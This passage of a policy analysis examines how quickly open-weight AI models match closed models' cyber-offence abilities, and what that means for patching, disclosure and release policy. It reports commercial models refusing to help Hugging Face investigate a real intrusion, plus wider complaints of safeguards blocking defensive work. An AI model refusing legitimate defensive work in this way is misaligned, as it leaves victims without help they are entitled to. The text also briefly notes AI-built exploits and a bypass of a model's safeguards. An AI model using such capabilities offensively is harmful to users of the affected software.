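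Since 2021, China has also required companies there to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days and barred them from sharing the details with most foreign organisations. If the government had tightened these rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and Glasswing would have looked more effective than it was. Mosk found no sign of such a tightening, since independent researchers published the same share of Chinese flaws as before.

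The large non-Chinese firms work under rules more like the members' and could buy the same public models. But Anthropic did not name the 40 or more organisations that got access at launch, so a few of the 26 may have had Mythos Preview too, which would make the effect look too small.

Neither comparison can show how much the model would help an ordinary company, because Anthropic chose firms that make some of the world's most widely used software and already employ strong security teams. A regional hospital with the same access might get a long list of possible flaws and have nobody to check it.

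Mosk also found no sign that the extra disclosures helped attackers. The share of members' disclosed flaws that were used in attacks fell after the launch because members disclosed more flaws. The number that attackers used within three months of disclosure stayed at about six and a half a month. The data rule out a doubling of that number but not a moderate change in either direction.

That result provides little evidence about what happens once open models catch up. In the comparison with non-Chinese firms, the last flaws came out in May and Mosk followed each for three months, so the observation ended at the end of August, just as Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

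### Defenders without access

After the July intrusion, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 records of what the attacker had done, and it wanted AI agents to work out which systems and passwords the attacker had reached. According to Commey, it first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, which the safeguards treated as an attempt to attack someone. Hugging Face did not name the companies.

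The victim finished the investigation with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the records of the break-in away from outside suppliers. Z.ai had published the model's weights less than a month earlier. A later release would have protected some targets from attackers but left this victim with an older model. This is one incident, and nobody has tested how often commercial models refuse to help with such investigations or how much GLM-5.2 improved this one.

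Developers could make such refusals less likely. Anthropic and OpenAI offer less restricted models to vetted security professionals, but an organisation under attack has no time to apply. Commey suggests an emergency mode for responders who have already proved their identity, or a tested model that the organisation keeps on its own computers. Hugging Face recommends keeping the safeguards on commercial models and having a self-hosted model in reserve.

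Independent researchers who search other companies' products for flaws were also left out, and now had to compete with the members' AI-assisted teams. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. After the launch, those who had worked only on members' products reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there, and about two and a half times as many in the products of other non-Chinese companies. If the pattern holds, firms without the model got some extra attention from human researchers. But these specialists had been reporting fewer flaws in members' products before the launch, and the drop was only about one flaw per specialist every two years.

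Open-source maintainers benefited only partly from Glasswing. Much commercial software depends on code that volunteers or small teams maintain, and Glasswing's members could search that code for flaws. The Linux Foundation was a member, and Anthropic's donations went to open-source security. But maintainers who receive many reports still have to repair each real flaw, and some of the reports will be wrong.

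Z.ai's own search adds to maintainers' workload. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai found 2,436 flaws in open-source projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. Only 53 of the findings were public when Z.ai announced the model on 14 August, and it kept the others private while it notified the projects. The customary 90 days from the announcement would have given maintainers until 12 November. The weights were public for about eleven weeks of that time, so anyone could have run the same model on the same code.

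Evidence on small firms and hospitals is scarce. JPMorganChase is the only launch partner that mainly uses software rather than making or distributing it. Hospitals can benefit indirectly when Microsoft or Cisco repairs a product they use, but this doesn't cover the specialised equipment that only hospitals buy. Open weights are also a limited substitute for access. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, and Commey notes that what a small hospital can use depends on its hardware and staff. Smaller models are easier to run, and jyn thinks anyone with some savings could keep GLM-5.3-Flash running day and night, but that applies to attackers as well as hospitals.

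Excluding a maker also excludes its customers, wherever they live. The Chinese companies with the most disclosed flaws include Tenda, TOTOLINK and TP-Link, which make routers. In Mosk's data, the Chinese products that attackers exploited were mostly routers and cameras, which the attackers used to build large networks of infected devices. The first evidence of an attack on these products typically came 175 days after disclosure, compared with the day of disclosure for Glasswing members' products. Owners of Chinese routers may have more time to update them, or the attacks may simply go unnoticed for months.

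### From discovery to a finished fix

Someone has to confirm a reported flaw, write a fix, test it and release it, and then users have to install it. AI has mainly sped up the finding. Pesoli and colleagues argue that this moves the bottleneck to the later steps, and they set out the cost of each repair that a maker accepts as

cost per accepted fix = (*C*_G + *C*_V + *C*_R + *C*_T) / (*N* × *π*)

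Here *C*_G is the cost of generating *N* possible flaws, *C*_V the cost of checking them, *C*_R the cost of writing patches and tests, and *C*_T the cost of reviewing, disclosing and shipping the repairs. The share of possible flaws that turn out to be real is *π*.

Suppose a model sends an open-source project 200 possible flaws, half of them real. Checking each one takes two hours, and each real flaw takes another six hours to fix and four to review and ship the fix. The total is 400 + 600 + 400 = 1,400 hours, or 70 weeks for two volunteers who each give ten hours a week. If AI cut the time for checking and writing fixes by three-quarters, 650 hours would remain, or about seven and a half months of work. Even if those two steps took no time, reviewing and shipping the fixes would take 20 weeks, which is most of a five-month lag between closed and open-weight models. More volunteers, or money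 to pay them, would help this project more than a better model for finding flaws.

A well-staffed project can move much faster. Mozilla reported that Mythos Preview had found 271 bugs for version 150 of its Firefox browser, 180 of them serious. It fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026. Mozilla had connected the AI to its existing systems for testing code automatically, removing duplicate reports and shipping fixes to users.

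Mosk's figures for larger companies can be compared with the lag between closed and open-weight models. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes flaws found by researchers to product makers, records when it reported each flaw and when the fix came out. Before Glasswing, the typical fix for a member's product took about 109 days, and only 28 per cent came within 90. Members did not slow down after getting Mythos Preview, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. The data cover only flaws that makers had repaired, so they leave out the slowest cases. Some makers may also take months out of habit, because a flaw that only they know about seems less urgent.

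Groups had the model or the clearinghouse for very different lengths of time before GLM-5.3's weights came out around 28 August.

| Who | Starting date | Days before GLM-5.3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing launch partners and the 40 or more others admitted at the launch | 7 April or earlier | 143 or more |
| IBM | 19 May | 101 |
| About 150 further organisations | 2 June | 87 |
| Anyone relying on Gold Eagle | 14 July or later | 45 at most |

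Only the organisations admitted at the launch had more than the typical 109 days. The others would have had to work faster than makers usually do, even if they had found every flaw on their first day.

The number of unrepaired flaws may also be larger than the disclosures suggest. Members found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month and had not yet disclosed most of them. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the thirteen firms. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months. The calculation is crude because disclosures were still rising and some flaws were in other people's software, but it suggests that repairs were falling behind discovery.

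### From a published fix to an installed one

A published fix protects only those who install it. Linux distributions, which package software for many servers, usually ship fixes quickly. The typical flaw in members' products was fixed in the distributions a day after disclosure, but about one in six still had no fix after 90 days. Mosk has no data on when users installed the fixes, but cites research showing that many install them slowly.

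Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. They used to need rare skills to turn that knowledge into an attack. In Anthropic's tests on published security patches, Mythos Preview built working attacks for 8 of 18 Firefox patches and 8 of 21 Windows kernel patches. Anthropic's public models could also do this with their safeguards off, but less often.

In an October test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into attacks for about $1,000 each. It succeeded on all six releases that came out between 17 September and 26 October. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours and let the attacker read files on the victim's computer. Each attack also needed an unpublished flaw, so the public fixes alone would not have been enough.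 Mozilla closed that flaw on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it.

Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed, which suggests that a maker's choices can still make a large difference. A stronger model might succeed. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* cautions that the researchers worked in a specially prepared environment and that an ordinary user could not necessarily repeat the attack. But costs may fall. Kumari reports that Anthropic used the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to build an attack from a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and one other known flaw, using 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40.

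Once a public open-weight model can build attacks from published fixes, the lag behind closed models no longer protects anyone from those attacks. If an attacker needs two days to build an attack from a new fix and installing the fix takes two weeks, users are exposed for twelve days, however early the original warning came. Epoch AI therefore urged developers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Slow installation does less harm before open models catch up, because fewer attackers can exploit a published fix.

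### Two timelines for a five-month lag

In the two invented cases below, selected vendors get access to a closed model on 7 April, and an open-weight model with the same ability is released on 7 September. One vendor, which makes a browser that updates itself, has access from the first day. The other, which makes industrial controllers, joins the access programme on 2 June.

| Step | Browser | Industrial controller |
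|---|---|---|
| Maker gets the model | 7 April | 2 June |
| Maker finds the flaw, two weeks later | 21 April | 16 June |
| Fix comes out | 2 June, after six weeks | 3 October, after the typical 109 days |
| Users have installed it | 16 June, by automatic update | 15 January, at the yearly shutdown |
| Position on 7 September | Protected for 83 days | Exposed for the next 130 days |

The lag could have been more than two months shorter without putting the browser's users at risk from this flaw, but the controller's fix comes almost four weeks after the open-weight model.

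Earlier access would have helped the controller's maker but not the operators. With access to the model from 7 April, the maker would have had a fix by 8 August, a month before the open release. The operators would still have waited until January to install it, because they cannot stop the plant sooner. From September the published fix would also have helped attackers find the flaw. To protect the plant in time, the operators would have to bring the shutdown forward or block outside access to the controllers.

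They can start isolating the controllers as soon as they hear the general warning, without knowing which flaw the maker will find. The job takes ten months, so a team working at a steady pace would have isolated half of them by 7 September. If the team began with the controllers that anyone can reach over the internet, an attacker could reach most of the remaining ones only after breaking into the plant's own network.

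## When an uncertain forecast justifies action

Operators who need ten months to secure their controllers cannot wait for proof, because the proof would be the open-weight model itself. They have to treat a finding about a closed model as an alarm that may be wrong. The alarm is false if no dangerous open-weight model follows, or if one does but causes little harm, as Lambert argued in early October about GLM-5.3. It is missed if people already have the weights when someone discovers the danger, and late if it leaves too little time to prepare. Waiting for better evidence reduces false alarms but leads to more late ones.

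### Starting now or waiting

Suppose the operators can pay *c* to start work today, or wait. If no open-weight model with the capability arrives within the time the work takes, waiting costs them nothing, because they can start later and will know more by then. If one does arrive within that time, they suffer a loss *L* that starting today would have prevented. Waiting therefore costs *p* × *L* on average, where *p* is the probability of an arrival within the preparation time, and the operators should start today if

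*p* × *L* > *c*

or, put another way, if *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. The rule is slightly too kind to waiting, since people who wait may not notice when they have to start.

The operators can isolate or replace their controllers, and either job takes ten months. Judging by past lags, an open-weight model has about a 90 per cent chance of matching a closed one in that time. If the operators think there is a 50 per cent chance that the capability would work against their equipment, *p* is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 per cent. The costs and losses in this example are invented.

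| | Isolate the controllers | Replace the controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0.3 million | $5 million |
| Loss prevented if the model arrives | $4 million | $10 million |
| Average saving at 45 per cent | $1.8 million | $4.5 million |
| Lowest probability that justifies the cost | 7.5 per cent | 50 per cent |

The same forecast justifies isolating the controllers but not replacing them. Once the operators have isolated the controllers, replacement would prevent only the remaining $6 million of losses, so it would be worth its cost only if *p* exceeded 83 per cent. If a tester then showed that the capability works on this equipment, *p* would rise to 90 per cent and replacement would be just worth its cost. Better evidence is therefore valuable to operators considering replacement, but it hardly matters for isolation, which is worth its cost even if the finding has only a one-in-ten chance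 of applying to their controllers.

Isolation also keeps out attackers who have no AI. If that saved the operators another $0.3 million, isolation would pay for itself even if no open-weight model ever arrived. Measures like this should come first because they are worth their cost even if the forecast is wrong. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) find in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the AI-assisted campaigns observed so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. They also cite a March 2026 judgement by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by current models are noisy and fairly easy to detect. Basic repairs and better monitoring should therefore be among the first measures.

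The rule is much less useful for catastrophes. If a pandemic would cost $1 trillion and a $1 billion programme would prevent it, any probability above 0.1 per cent justifies the programme. No test of a model can distinguish a probability of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.01 per cent, so the decision depends on a guess. Protective equipment is easier to justify than most biosecurity spending because it would also help in a natural pandemic.

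### Repeated false alarms

Operators who act on forty alarms, each with a 7.5 per cent chance of being true, will be right three times on average. They break even, spending $12 million on isolation to prevent $12 million in losses. They also respond to 37 false alarms, after which many may start to ignore new ones.

Whoever issues the warnings has to count this. If each false alarm does *k* worth of damage by making people ignore later ones, the rule becomes

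*p* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *k*

Setting *k* at $0.5 million raises the lowest probability that justifies a warning about isolation from 7.5 per cent to about 18 per cent. This value is a guess, and *k* probably grows if people already doubt the source. Woodward and Rogoyski write that AI companies, which need enormous capital, mix announcements of small improvements with others that might count as "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", including some about dangerous cyber capabilities.

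A company can limit the damage from false alarms by making warnings that outsiders can check. Anthropic's forecast that rivals would match Mythos Preview in six to twelve months was slightly wrong, but people could see by how much. Nobody can check a company's statement that it is unable to rule out a biological danger in the same way. Companies can also ask for modest measures when the evidence is weak and save demanding ones for when it is strong, so that a false alarm does little harm to the people who responded.

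### Who is delayed when a developer withholds a model

Defenders who cannot prepare faster would benefit from a later open release. Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, the source of the formula for a defender's head start, examines whether holding a model back achieves this.

In his model, a developer already has a dual-use model and must decide who gets it. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and rich criminal groups, can look for a substitute through theft, distillation or a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many separate organisations that maintain software and run networks, and they can also look for substitutes. A social planner subtracts the harms of each policy from its benefits, including a one-off harm from releasing weights that nobody can recall.

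If a group finds substitutes at a rate of *λ* a year, the probability that it has one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*λt*). Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they take an average of about 1.05 and 1.43 years to find a substitute. If the model were withheld for a year, 61 per cent of the adversaries and 50 per cent of the defenders would have a substitute by the end of it. Immediate release would give everyone the model, raising the share with access by 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders. Whenever adversaries find substitutes faster and the model is equally useful to both groups, release adds more for the defenders.

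That does not settle the matter in favour of release, because opportunistic attackers would rarely find a substitute and so would gain almost the whole capability. Release can also add more to adversaries than to defenders, for example 3.7 times as much when the substitution rates are 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders. Commey proves that, with everything else fixed, there can be a threshold rate of adversary substitution above which open release is better than permanent control. The threshold is lower when wide participation improves defence more, and there is no threshold if opportunistic misuse is severe enough.

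He then compares four policies, first with the baseline numbers and then with 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Welfare is in arbitrary units.

| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Access only through the developer | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Chosen defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
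| Open weights with few restrictions at once | −1.955 | 6.8% |

At baseline, the best head start for the chosen defenders lasts 1.72 years. Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allows. The share of combinations in which permanent control does best rises with the severity of opportunistic misuse, from 2.5 per cent in the lowest quarter of the misuse range to 38.2 per cent in the highest.

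The shares depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities. Narrower ranges cut the share for permanent control to 7.7 per cent, and wider ones raise it to 32.3 per cent. He also states that the evidence does not settle either substitution rate. AISI's lag of four to seven months is the time between model releases, not the time a criminal group needs to get a usable substitute or mount an attack with it. Nobody has measured how quickly defenders turn access into working protection either, or how much harm comes from attackers who act only once a model is easy to get.

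The head-start formula can still be used to estimate the benefit of holding a model back for longer. Operators who need ten months on average to finish repairs have about a 40 per cent chance of finishing first in a seven-month window, assuming the baseline adversary. Extending the window to two years raises this to 55 per cent, and no window raises it above 56 per cent, because the adversary keeps looking for a substitute. If the operators instead work twice as fast, they have a 61 per cent chance with a seven-month window. Under these assumptions, spending money on faster repairs helps more than extending the window to two years.

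This applies especially when a closed developer restricts access to its model, because the only way the restriction delays another company from releasing an equally capable open-weight model is by making distillation harder.

Biology may need a different policy. If defences take years to build, very few defenders would finish within any realistic window, so a head start would achieve little. An irreversible release could also do enormous harm, which favours permanent control in Commey's model. A temporary window suits cyber defence better because well-run software projects can repair flaws in weeks.

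### Who gains from the alarm

Critics say closed developers exaggerate the danger of open-weight models to protect their own sales. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe says many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held", but thinks companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable because they spend huge sums and have few lasting advantages over cheaper rivals. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* makes the related complaint that leaders of closed companies describe their more open competitors as inherently risky.

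Amodei answered the charge on 27 July in a post for Anthropic, writing that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, he argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. He instead wants tighter controls on chips for authoritarian governments, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for capable models, open or closed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The first two would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so his proposals do not remove the conflict of interest.

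The Decoder points out in his favour that Anthropic's warnings helped bring about an American ban on its own models. According to the Stimson Center, Amazon told the White House on 12 June about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the government then barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic had to withdraw both models entirely. Raising the alarm can therefore harm a closed developer's business, although Anthropic may not have expected this.

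Supporters of open weights have commercial interests too. Commey notes that a company can gain by releasing weights if this undercuts a competitor's product or establishes a standard, while other people are harmed by misuse. Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Microsoft, which signed a public letter defending open weights in July, sell chips or computing to people who run such models. Lambert's publication, Interconnects AI, also signed. A motive is a reason to check a finding, and most cyber findings can be checked. CAISI and AISI have tested both open-weight and closed models, and their results should count for more than statements from either camp.

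### What an announcement gives away

An announcement can spur on attackers as well as open developers. Commey's model cannot show how much this matters, because its actors do not learn from one another, but his formula shows how large the effect would have to be to outweigh the benefit of warning operators. If an announcement doubled the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, the operators' chance of finishing first in seven months would fall from 40 per cent to 32 per cent. Without a warning, they probably would not start, and their chance would be close to zero.

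The announcement harms organisations that ignore it, because it lets attackers reach them sooner without helping them, so a warning that few people act on could do more harm than good. This is another reason to leave the method out of an announcement and send the details directly to people who will use them.

### The case for open weights

Microsoft's July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than two hundred signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. They accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Many independent teams can examine an open-weight model and find its flaws. A closed model can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders cannot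 see, and when everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

Events that summer gave them good evidence. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when Anthropic withdrew its models in June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. In July Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model after commercial ones refused to help investigate the attack on it. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that several security researchers had already complained that safeguards blocked defensive work. Eight of the eleven other organisations that launched Project Glasswing with Anthropic also signed the letter, so they wanted comparable open-weight models even though they could use the strongest closed model available.

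The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but thinks that limiting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated actors. The Stimson Center fears that restriction distracts from repairing systems, and notes that the administration has proposed cutting $700 million from CISA's budget for 2027. If the most dangerous attackers will get the capability anyway, the sensible response to a warning is to repair systems and give every defender the best available tools.

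Amodei agrees with the signatories about access, competition and customers' control over their data. He disputes their claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, citing biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, but defences would take years to build even in the best case. The comparison with open-source software is also weaker in biology, because having more people look for flaws in human immunity would not produce a patch. Even for software, as Commey points out, extra users add protection only if they put it to use. The case for open weights is therefore strongest in cyber defence, where organisations can install fixes that others find, and weakest where no defence exists yet.

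Leicht thinks supporters will lose the political argument if they only repeat it. Officials accepted Fable 5 because Anthropic could show that its filters blocked dangerous requests, and no developer can promise this for published weights. He suggests research on removing a dangerous ability so thoroughly that nobody can easily train it back in.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

The US clearinghouse for software flaws opened 98 days after Anthropic's April announcement, more than two-thirds of the way from that announcement to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Starting the response automatically would save much of this time, and several proposals go partway towards this.

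Amodei's mandatory tests would take place before release, though The Free Press Journal's *'Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models'* reports that he says they need support from other countries, including China. The US order of June 2026 lets the government examine selected models for up to 30 days before release. Leicht expects officials to use that option more often, for instance by prolonging the tests. Özcan and colleagues want safety institutes to set danger thresholds for open-weight models. Above a threshold, only vetted researchers could download the weights, while others might use the model in a closed test environment.

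Commey would tie a release to finished work, such as tested patches, and reopen the decision if foreign weights appear, running costs fall sharply or defenders miss their targets. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving closed developers an antitrust exemption so they can cooperate on security. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a schedule, once each had passed independent risk tests. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, suggests that the United States and China set up emergency hotlines and share information about people who try to misuse AI.

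| Proposal | What sets it off | What it does if no open-weight model follows |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests (Anthropic) | A capable model nears release | Closed developers still pay for tests, which may find other dangers |
| Government screening (June order) | The government selects a closed model | Customers get the closed model up to 30 days later |
| Tiered release (Özcan and colleagues) | An open-weight model passes a threshold | No one faces a restriction, but institutes have paid to set the thresholds |
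| Release tied to repairs (Commey) | Defenders finish agreed work | The repairs still protect against other attackers |
| Scheduled open releases (Manhattan Institute) | A developer claims the exemption and its model passes | American developers supply open-weight models themselves, after testing |
| US–China channels (Chan) | Someone misuses AI, or a crisis begins | Both governments can still use them for attacks with closed models |

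Testing an open-weight model is the most reliable way to learn what it can do, but it leaves very little time to act. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after Moonshot announced the model and four days before it released the weights. Findings from a closed model can come months earlier, but they are less certain evidence of what an open-weight model will be able to do. They are therefore a good basis for warning people and making inexpensive repairs, while a restriction on a particular open-weight model can wait until someone has tested that model.

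None of these proposals automatically releases money when a closed model shows a dangerous capability. A government could set up a repair fund that releases money once an independent tester confirms the finding. The fund would pay immediately for measures like isolating controllers, but would pay to replace them only if further tests showed that the danger applied to that equipment. If no open-weight model gained the capability, the government would still have some useful repairs and most of its money.

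Restrictions need an expiry date for the same reason. Based on past lags, an open-weight model has about a 90 per cent chance of matching a closed one within a year, so a restriction that lapses after twelve months would cover most of the period in which a match is likely. To extend it, officials would have to justify it again with newer evidence.

A forecast can also fail for reasons unrelated to what developers can build. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke describes a Chinese proposal for new export controls that has raised fears that Beijing will cut off the supply of open-weight models. She does not think Beijing is doing so now. If it did, isolating the controllers would still have made them safer, but a government that had banned open releases at home would have left its defenders with fewer models to use.
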